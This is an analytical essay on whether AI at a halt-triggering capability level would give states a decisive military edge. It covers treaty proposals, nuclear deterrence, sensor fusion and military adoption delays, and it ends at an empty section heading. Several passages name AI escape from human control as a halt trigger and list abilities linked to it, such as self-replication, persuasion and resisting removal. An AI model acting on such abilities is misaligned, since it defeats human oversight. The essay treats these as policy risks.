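# Would AI at the Capability Level That Triggers a Halt Give a Military Advantage?

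## Halt thresholds and the claim that they mark a military prize

A halt threshold, or trigger, is a level of artificial intelligence (AI) capability at which the parties to an international agreement would stop further frontier training. This training is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Proponents of a halt want states to stop before a model can do catastrophic harm, either through malicious use or by escaping its developer's control. A common objection is that a capability dangerous enough to trigger a halt would also be useful in war, so states would break the agreement as soon as it required them to stop.

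Governments have not agreed to any such halt, and only proposals for one exist. The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

### What would trigger a halt

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, has the simplest design. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would promise in advance to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. The proposal builds on a recommendation in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists for "if-then commitments", which take effect only if a frontier model turns out to have red-line capabilities. This promise is easier to make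 because signatories don't have to stop anything until the danger appears, but it might also be harder to keep.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a procedure for triggering a halt. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, serves only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine. Government AI safety institutes then test those models during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, the states must make sure that development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military models as well as civilian ones. The trigger is therefore an expert judgment, which a party that dislikes it can dispute. The paper acknowledges that the tests are immature. It cites researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability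 is probably safe, while a model which passes may still be unable to do the dangerous thing in practice.

A halt can also use a compute limit in place of a capability test. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit every training run above 10^24 operations and monitor every run between 10^22 and 10^24. They want to stop before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. AGI could automate AI research and so lead to superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to reach that point, so they deliberately set the limit low. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1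 took about four times as much compute as the limit allows.

The lists of feared capabilities vary less than the designs. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked in June 2026 for mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tests, described in his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let a government block a model's release, not its training. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), lists autonomous replication or improvement first. Scholefield and colleagues give a longer list from other pause proposals that includes deception, persuasion, political strategy and long-horizon planning. Four triggers recur often enough to count as standard: cyber attack, help with weapons of mass destruction,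 automated AI research and escape from human control.

### Why armed forces would want the same things

Cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction have obvious military uses. Automated research matters to a defence ministry because an AI that can do research on AI can probably also do research on radar, missiles and drones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists military applications that strategic writers expect from very advanced AI. These include new weapons of mass destruction, defences against such weapons, cyber attacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, massed autonomous drones, extremely rapid growth in industrial output, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy.

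A halt threshold based on escape from human control fits the claim less well, because no military wants a system that disobeys it. But a military could use most of the abilities that would let an AI escape. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment with contributors from 33 countries, associates loss of control with abilities including offensive cyber skill, general research ability, autonomous replication, persuasion and an AI's awareness of its own situation. An obedient AI that could plan for weeks, copy itself across an enemy's network and survive attempts to remove it would be a formidable weapon.

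The objection is that this overlap encourages defection, meaning continuing or resuming training that an agreement forbids, openly or in secret. Once a model crosses the threshold and the halt applies, each government knows that a militarily valuable capability is within reach, suspects that its rivals know it too, and cannot be sure that they have stopped. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes both companies and countries as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. There is also little to keep a great power in compliance. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the pessimistic case in which the parties cannot technically switch off one another's chips, and concludes that the main remaining reason to comply is the reputational damage from a violation. He also recommends letting signatories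 withdraw lawfully on four months' notice, partly so that they can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. A state that withdrew this way and resumed training would not break the agreement, but its rivals would face much the same danger as if it had defected.

### The claim of decisive advantage

The strength of the temptation depends on the size of the prize, which some influential writers consider very large. They usually claim that the leader in AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014, and his own definition, as Mateusz quotes it in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

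Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the fullest case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. He argues that once AI systems do the work of improving AI, progress accelerates, and a lead of a few months can become the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superhuman ones. The leader would use those systems to develop superhuman hacking, billions of drones, better sensors and targeting, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He argues that this advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that the leader could destroy a rival's military power without heavy losses of its own.

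Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more guarded in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), where the statements that Amadori and colleagues quote are both conditional on a monopoly. The three compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and they expect that a state with a strategic monopoly through AI could reorder world affairs as it liked.

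Amodei argues that AI's military advantage would come from the quantity of intellect it supplies. If a data centre can hold the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, a country can assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. AI is then likely to be "the dominant source of military and economic power", and a nation three years behind could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he therefore calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He does want to slow development and seek coordination with China on safety, while keeping export controls on chips.

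These writers make different assumptions about how large a lead must be. Amodei's comparison to Marines fighting swordsmen depends on a gap of three years. Aschenbrenner thinks months would be enough, but only because he expects automated research to produce far more progress in that time. If research speeds up less than he expects, a lead of a few months would give a smaller advantage. All of them are describing superintelligence or something close to it, whereas a well-designed halt would apply earlier.

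It helps to separate three strengths of claim, since evidence for a weak one often does duty for a strong one:

- A *useful* capability makes existing military work faster or cheaper, as when software sorts satellite images, and leaves the likely outcome of a war between great powers about where it was.
- A *significant* one changes that outcome or the bargaining before it, at a price. Mateusz gives the example of a United States strong enough to be sure of eventual victory over a large hostile coalition, though with sizable losses.
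- A *decisive* one removes the price, or lowers it so far that rivals must submit.

A government has little reason to break a treaty and invite sanctions for a capability that is merely useful. If the capability is decisive, ordinary penalties stop working because the defector expects to dictate terms to the states that would impose them. Fear also gives honest parties a reason to defect. The case is harder to judge when the advantage is significant but not decisive, because whether it tempts a government depends on how large it is, how long it lasts and how honest the government believes its rivals are.

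### From model to military result

A powerful model becomes an advantage in war only through several further steps. Cyber attack makes a convenient illustration.

1. *Capability.* The model must be able to do the task in the field as well as in a test. Here, it finds and exploits flaws in real, defended networks without help.
2. *Adoption.* Armed forces must turn the model into equipment, training, doctrine and organisation. A cyber command has to run the model on secure computers, rehearse with it and prepare attacks on particular targets.
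3. *Effect against an adapting enemy.* The other side patches its software, disconnects what it cannot patch, and may use a similar model to search for the same flaws.
4. *Duration of the lead.* The advantage must last until there is a crisis in which to use it. A rival that reaches the same capability six months later may close the opening before anyone has used it.
5. *Political gain.* The blackout or the blinded radar has to make a government concede something, and the concession must be worth more than the retaliation.

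Sceptics say that at least one of these links fails. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage on a frontier model is supposed to become military domination while manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances, logistics and deployment get little attention. He still accepts that America cannot simply halt while China continues, so doubt about the size of the prize does not by itself make someone willing to give up the race.

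Mateusz disputes the last step of the argument. He says the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. American forces did bring down the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within weeks, but they failed to produce the political order the United States wanted, which rather supports his point. The point is limited, though, because a state that only wanted to disarm a rival or stop its AI programme would not need to govern the country afterwards.

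Each additional link makes the sceptic look more likely to be right. If each of the five links had an independent 80% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But the links are not independent. An AI that could do most intellectual work might also plan its own adoption, answer the enemy's countermeasures and lengthen the lead by improving its successor, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner expects. A weak link can also reduce the advantage without eliminating it. Slow adoption, for instance, may turn a decisive advantage into a significant one.

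Someone can doubt that AI at this level would give a military advantage and still think it dangerous. Mateusz observes that an AI system might be able to destabilise civilisation, or take it over, without being able to reliably shift the geopolitical order in one side's favour. A government that believed AI posed this danger but offered no reliable advantage would have good reason to want a halt and little reason to cheat on it.

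### The threshold model and its successors

The word "prize" can mean either the model that crossed the threshold or what further training would produce.

The threshold model still exists after training stops. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines a regime like that of Scher and colleagues and notes that it can safely let people keep running existing systems, because these are not catastrophically dangerous. Once catastrophically dangerous systems exist, authorities would also have to monitor their use, down to small clusters of chips, which may be prohibitively difficult. A halt that applies at a dangerous capability therefore leaves the leading state with a dangerous model, which it can put to military use without defecting unless the agreement also restricts use. A state some months behind is at a disadvantage because it must keep training just to catch up. Finke therefore expects signatories'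 incentives to depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next state.

The leader's reason to defect, then, is to build the next model. *AI breakout time*, an essay on how to enforce a pause, explains why a higher threshold makes this more tempting. Existing models already speed up the development of the next ones, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than the fifth before it. If the threshold is high, a defector starts close to that capability and already has a model that is very useful for research. The low cap that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to avoid this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest another remedy in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would keep newer models in service, but use for AI research only those that finished training perhaps nine months earlier.

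The distinction limits what evidence about present systems can prove. Field data may show that a model at the threshold gives an army only a modest and short-lived edge, which should matter to a follower tempted to train up to that level. A leader could accept that evidence and still want the successor. To persuade that leader, the sceptic has to argue that more capable systems will also face slow armed forces, adapting enemies and rivals close behind, which nobody can test until those systems are trained. The decision to defect would rest on believed advantage, meaning what leaders expect a capability to let them do to their rivals, well before anyone could measure the actual advantage.

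## What strategic analysis says about AI and victory in war

Nobody has fought a war with AGI, so much of the debate about how large a military advantage it would give rests on reasoning from how war works. Two American political scientists, Alex Weisiger and James Fearon, have made detailed sceptical cases, both granting for the sake of argument that the technology will work. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, assumes that AGI arrives and asks what a general could do with it. Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), uses "AGI" for everything from present models to superintelligence, so he means his argument to cover a threshold model and its successors.

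### Outthinking an enemy who adapts

AGI might help a commander make better decisions or faster ones, and Weisiger considers the two separately. Game theorists know that the value of better decisions is limited. An enemy can predict a commander who always does the sensible thing, so commanders who face capable enemies vary what they do. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender can put reserves on only one side. The attack succeeds 90% of the time against the side without reserves and 10% of the time against the side with them. If the defender tosses a coin to place the reserves, the attacker's chance of success is 50% on either side, however intelligent the attacker is. Fearon similarly argues that an AGI cannot foresee the result of a general's private coin toss, at least until the order goes out.

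This limit applies only to prediction, though. If AI gave the attacker weapons that raised its chance of success against the reserves from 10% to 50%, its overall chance of success would be 70% with the same coin toss.

Weisiger then argues that even a well-chosen gamble can fail. Germany beat France in 1940 by drawing Allied forces into the Low Countries while its main attack came through the Ardennes. Had the French and British generals understood this sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the plan as the best one available, but its success would still have depended on the enemy making a mistake. Better estimates of the odds help more over hundreds of decisions than in a campaign that a country fights once. Weisiger also expects a newly deployed military AGI to have blind spots, as present systems do, which a motivated enemy would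 look for.

Prepared defences are the third obstacle. Any force that masses in one place is vulnerable to modern firepower, so defenders disperse, hide, combine different arms and give up ground to gain time. An AGI that could simulate all of this might find the plan of attack with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects even that plan to result in heavy losses.

A drone swarm with faster-than-human reactions could overwhelm a local defence, but Weisiger points to Ukraine, where both sides have countered the growing use of drones with jamming and netting. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes a later development, in which fields are strewn with fibre-optic cable from drones that crews steer by wire and that radio jamming cannot stop. Because each side attacks whatever is hurting it most, an army with AGI would keep losing its best machines, and the rate at which factories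 replaced them would limit what it could do.

The side that won the battle would still have to govern a population. Weisiger cites Afghanistan and Iraq, as Mateusz does, and adds that people may resist an occupier harder if they suspect that every friendly message is AI-generated propaganda.

Most of this argument depends on the opponent being able to adapt. Weisiger accepts that AI would widen the gap between advanced armies and unprepared ones, which was already plain in Iraq in 2003. He expects real but smaller gains against an advanced military without AGI. He also thinks many of the benefits of speed would come from AI well short of AGI. If he is right, armed forces could still pursue those benefits under a halt, and they would gain less by cheating.

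Other writers disagree with him from both directions. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that AGI could push war beyond the speed of human thought, but expects victory to depend on commanders' stated intent and officers' education, neither of which the model provides. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, doubts that AGI will arrive at all and puts the chance of it appearing by dates as late as 2041 at about zero. He argues that machines cannot supply the judgement that guides military decisions, and that war remains a costly form of bargaining between people willing to die. The bargaining argument would still hold if AGI arrived, so a sceptic about military advantage does not need Lindsay's forecast, which is a riskier premise.

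### Why a second strike is hard to disarm

These frictions wouldn't matter much if AI could disarm a nuclear power in a single attack. The obstacle is a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Fearon agrees with the strategist Thomas Schelling that nuclear weapons changed politics because they can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To reverse that change, AI would have to let its owner either destroy practically every enemy nuclear weapon in a first strike or stop practically every one launched.

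A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Suppose there are 110 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about one in three (0.99^110 ≈ 0.33). A single miss could be ruinous, because one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who spoke on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026.

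The outcomes would not be independent, since one flaw in shared software could make many shots fail at once. This strengthens Fearon's deeper objection. The strike would consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and he does not see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

The target would also respond. Fearon's list of countermeasures is long:

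- Decoys multiply the places that an attacker has to hit.
- Air gaps, which physically separate computers from outside networks, protect command systems. Officers can supplement encrypted radio with printed tables of random codes.
- Missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces.
- Bombs can travel by other routes than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because American missile defences worried it. A state could also smuggle small devices into enemy cities, perhaps along with illegal drugs.

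A cyber attack that got past the air gaps would probably disable command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some of these countermeasures are themselves alarming. For example, missiles that need no contact after launch are hard to hijack but also hard to call back. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence in such ways could be costly and dangerous.

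He concludes that military strength matters less in conflicts between nuclear powers than it did between major powers before nuclear weapons. An intense conflict used to be like a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decided the result. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more as on which is stronger.

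Winter-Levy's example is North Korea, which has a minuscule economy and a population less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have needed a great-power ally to survive. Now its nuclear weapons deter invasion, and America's thousands of additional warheads have not persuaded the Kim government to stop building more. The example is imperfect because North Korea can also bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, as Fearon notes, and because the regime survived for decades with Chinese support before it had a bomb. Winter-Levy's second example, Russia, avoids both problems. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Moscow on matters the Russians care about enough.

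A state that defected from a halt and grew enormously rich through AI could probably outproduce its nuclear rivals in most weapons and still be unable to dictate to them on anything for which they would risk nuclear war. That would fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

### Can a computer find everything that is hidden?

The argument so far assumes that some weapons will stay hidden. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist, who argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the attacker faces some problems that no computer could solve. According to Fearon, Geist thinks theoretical computer science makes it certain that AGI could not do the sensor fusion that a disarming strike requires. Sensor fusion means combining radar, sonar, satellite images and other data into one picture. In a 2025 working paper, Geist and Alvin Moon look more broadly at the limits that physics and computational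 complexity place on AGI.

Geist also co-wrote *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study with seven authors. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the study treats information fusion as NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists think none exists.

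Matching reports from different sensors can be difficult because the number of possible matches grows quickly with the number of objects. If three sensors each report ten objects, there are (10!)^2, or about 13 trillion, ways to decide which reports belong together. With twenty objects, there are about 6 × 10^36. Fast algorithms can pair up the reports of two sensors, but with three or more the general problem is NP-hard.

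Such a result has three limits. It concerns the hardest cases, and ordinary ones may be manageable. For example, mathematicians have found the provably shortest route through tens of thousands of points, although the travelling-salesman problem is also NP-hard. The result also concerns exact solutions, while a nuclear warhead needs only an approximate position. Finally, no country has more than a few dozen missile submarines, so an attacker never faces the problem at unlimited size. However, the defender can use decoys to make the case harder, and an attacker who must find every target has little use for a method that is right most of the time.

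Geist's other argument, from missing information, is stronger. If a submarine and a decoy produce identical readings, no computer can use those readings to tell them apart. But an attacker can buy better sensors, which may give different readings for the two. The outcome then depends on whether finding becomes cheaper than hiding, which cannot be determined from complexity theory. Finders have had the advantage before. Winter-Levy says that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through chokepoints such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

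AI could help either side. The RAND study describes fog-of-war machines that would coordinate decoys, generate false radio traffic and move troops while satellites are out of view. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views: Geist expects such deception to help preserve deterrence, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the approach of superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike.

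### What if the leader could simply outspend everyone?

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming strikes have always been physically possible but too expensive. His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side must spend to counter a weapon with what the other side spends to add it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million per missile, the country with the AI could keep building interceptors until it was safe. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics.

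The leader would spend the savings on several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and the faint surface wakes of submarines. Laser satellites would search for submarines to a depth of about 200 metres, and underwater drones would follow any that were found. The leader would also put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The interceptors weaken Fearon's argument most, because a strike could miss a few launchers and the interceptors could still stop the surviving missiles. More accurate warheads could also have smaller yields, which Pimpale thinks would reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo on using them.

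Pimpale's numbers do not fully support this conclusion. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but his example needs a hundredfold saving. He also cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Direct costs of what they sell make up 31% to 51% of their spending, and research and administration account for the rest. Automating all of the research and administration at no cost would therefore cut total spending by a factor of two to three. Pimpale expects direct costs to fall too, because the price of many components is mostly research and testing. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Such a fall seems plausible for electronics but harder to believe for propellant, launch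 operations and welding.

Submarines are also hard to find, Winter-Levy points out, because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation and most underwater drones have low endurance. An enemy can sabotage sensors in contested waters or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. He cites Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. Interceptors in orbit also could not stop a bomb already hidden in a harbour.

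Pimpale identifies a weakness in Fearon's case, which is that countermeasures cost money too. A state far behind in AI would have to keep finding new ones while its rival's costs fell. He thinks such a state might sabotage the leader's training runs, and that it would have to act early. A treaty would be another option, but he sees no incentive for the leader to join one that would benefit only the laggard. But satellite networks and thousands of interceptors take years to build, mostly in plain sight, so the leader would gain this kind of advantage long after the defection that made it possible.

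### Wars below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep, so states can still fight over many other things. The RAND study divides such wars into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

Its treatment of the first uses the Lanchester square law, an attrition model from the First World War that measures a force's strength as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog describes a battle between 300 autonomous fighters and 950 cheap drones, in which each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The ninefold figure is the estimated edge of Germany's Me 262 jet over the American P-51 in 1945,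 which the RAND analysts suggest is about as large an edge as anyone can expect over a capable enemy. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about the same as 200 J-20s.

ScienceBlog's claim that the swarm wins every time holds only under the square law, which assumes that every aircraft can engage every enemy. If the aircraft fought a series of duels instead, strength would rise in proportion to numbers, and the 300 fighters would win comfortably, by 2,700 to 950. Where the square law roughly applies, the advantage goes to the country that can build the largest number of adequate aircraft, which need not be the country with the best AI model.

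According to the study, AI would probably disrupt command less. Senior officers would still set objectives and let local units decide how to reach them, because headquarters lacks information that only forward units have, and AI does not change that. The study also suggests that AI may eventually favour defenders in cyber conflict by writing software with fewer flaws. However, the AI systems would themselves become targets, and an intruder who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to the whole network.

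AI could still matter in conventional war. According to the study, an army that reorganised itself around AI could beat one that added AI to its old methods. That advantage might well be significant, but it would depend as much on organisation as on owning the better model.

Fearon agrees that first users of AI could win conventional wars over limited stakes. He compares them to Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. On balance he expects AI to favour the defender once both sides have it, because better surveillance and targeting hurt whoever has to cross open ground, usually the attacker. He sees a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an important exception, since better targeting could help China disable American forces in the opening stage. Those forces would be harder to hit if the United States had time to deploy submarines and mobile launchers.

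Fearon concedes most on cyber attack. If both sides had penetrated each other's military networks, neither could trust its own plans, and he thinks this might discourage war a little. If only one side could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling the other's communications and sensors, its conventional forces would gain greatly, "at least in the short run". He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether the other side would notice in advance.

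Weisiger also considers cyber the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people, though he notes that cyber attacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every incentive to try. He expects air gaps to protect critical systems, but they are more practical for nuclear command than for aircraft, radars and supply units, which must exchange data constantly to fight.

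This concession matters a great deal for a halt because cyber attack is one of the standard triggers. A government planning to seize an island might need only to blind one rival for a few weeks, rather than gain power over all of them, and a short-lived advantage could be enough for that.

### Arguments that nobody can test

Superhuman research might also produce weapons nobody has anticipated. Weisiger admits that, almost by definition, no one can say what such a weapon would look like. Fearon compares this part of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He suggests air gaps to stop an AGI from hacking nuclear command systems. If the AGI can then brainwash the officers behind the air gap, his only reply is that nuclear weapons might not be among the five most urgent problems in such a world. He argues that if AGI could provide any power consistent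 with physics, racing to acquire that power makes little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

That is a reasonable rule for a policy debate, but it is little help in predicting what research will find. A strategist in 1930 who considered only known weapons would have left out the atomic bomb. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, says a very fast takeoff in AI could change the calculation about deterrence. Most of the sceptics' countermeasures need time, and a fast takeoff would leave less of it.

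Strategic reasoning can identify the points at which a better model might fail to lead to victory. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, Andrew Lohn looks for these points in examples from game theory, chess, athletics, cybersecurity and finance. He expects AI to provide some decisive advantages in particular contests, though bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit their number. He adds that even a decisive advantage in one contest may not bring victory in the larger conflict.

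Careful analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same facts about how likely each obstacle is to hold. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* recounts that two leading nuclear scholars warned in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and that they renewed the warning 17 years later. Fearon thinks mutually assured destruction will outlast AGI. No disarming strike has ever tested either view. Conventional uses of AI, by contrast, are getting some testing in war. US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

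The lack of trials affects attacker and target differently. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to doubt it, which helps to protect China. But China's leaders could not be sure how much the president doubted it, so they might put their forces on higher alert or strike first. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, therefore thinks stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do.

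LawAI argues that the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate. In either case, a government has less reason to race than Aschenbrenner supposes, unless it expects to disarm its rivals before they can react.

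## How quickly armed forces turn AI into usable strength

A state that hoped to use a new model before its rivals could react would need armed forces that could adopt it quickly. Armed forces have usually taken years to adopt new technology, and the inventor has often gained less from it than someone else.

### Cost, organisation and the aircraft carrier

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, explains this pattern with adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. How fast an innovation spreads, and who gains from it, depends on how much it costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation are hardest to adopt for forces that already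 excel at the old way of fighting.

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. As Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, it was the best navy in the world at using battleships, and it initially used carrier aircraft to spot for them. The Japanese and American navies had invested less in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power. The British did disable three Italian battleships at Taranto in November 1940, using biplanes from a single carrier. Thirteen months later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with modern monoplanes from six carriers.

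The carrier fits the theory well, but Horowitz's statistical evidence is weaker. He analysed 233 terrorist groups and inferred that less flexible organisations were less likely to adopt suicide bombing. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, argue that his data no longer support the theory once problems in his research design are corrected. They still think organisation matters, and found in other work that it slows the spread of drone warfare.

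Horowitz's 2018 article applies the theory to AI. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and notes that companies drive its development more than armies do. Military uses could therefore spread quickly and leave little first-mover advantage, which is the benefit a state gets from having a capability first rather than second. The advantage would be larger if the most important uses required purely military research, or computing power that few countries could afford. He also predicted that armed forces would more easily adopt uses that threatened nobody's career, such as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that was then teaching AI to label objects in drone video. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of drones would be harder because it would threaten the fighter pilots who dominate the US Air Force.

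Slow adoption doesn't automatically shrink a lead, though sceptics sometimes write as if it does. Suppose one state reaches a capability L months before its rival and needs A months to adopt it, while the rival needs B months. The first state's forces have the edge from month A until month L + B, a period of L + B − A months. If both states need five years, a six-month lead in models becomes a six-month lead in the field five years later. If the rival needs only four years, its forces can use the capability six months before the first state's forces can, despite starting later.

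Delay also supports the sceptic's case by giving the target time to prepare countermeasures and followers time to copy whatever worked. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-19th century, and once Prussia had worked out how to combine them, other armies adapted too. A state that defected from a halt would also be exposed to sanctions during its own adoption period, before its forces gained anything.

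### Eight reasons for delay

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study published by the Carnegie Endowment in August, describes the obstacles that take up those years. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defence industry and universities. He focuses on autonomous drones, which can navigate and make decisions without a human pilot. He sorts the obstacles into eight categories and considers how much each would still slow adoption if the United States were in a total war with an equally powerful opponent.

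| Barrier | An example from Steckler | What he expects in a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on hardware small enough for a drone | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Culture | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, although units were leaving the drones behind | Resistance at first, then change |
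| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Much faster procedures |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk drone | Among the first obstacles to fall |
| Industry | One manufacturer says that building drones in America, without Chinese parts, costs 100 times as much | Shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips persist |
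| Testing | The Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013 and waited until 2019 for clearance to operate | Faster tests, but still a minimum standard |
| Integration | During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, a warship captain put off an AI software update | Complex however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some delay as long as people answer for the use of force |

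The Apache example also shows that an army can adopt the wrong equipment. In Iraq in 2006, a task force paired drones with Apaches, and one of its commanders says that mission success rose from 80% to as much as 95%. The Army later tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Steckler's squadron was named top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for persisting with the idea. He also notes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

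He finds that armed forces adopt software that helps staff sort intelligence, choose targets and plan operations much faster than they adopt physical systems. This decision-support software needs no airframe or battery, costs less to test and can fit into existing jobs, whereas physical systems face all eight barriers at once. Horowitz's 2018 prediction has therefore held up fairly well, which is better evidence for his theory than a case picked in hindsight.

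Steckler chose autonomous drones partly because they are among the hardest cases, so his examples overstate how long software would be delayed. The examples also come mostly from the American armed forces in peacetime or in limited wars. China, which puts more emphasis on spreading technology through its forces, might face fewer such delays.

### Maven, from a white dot to a programme of record

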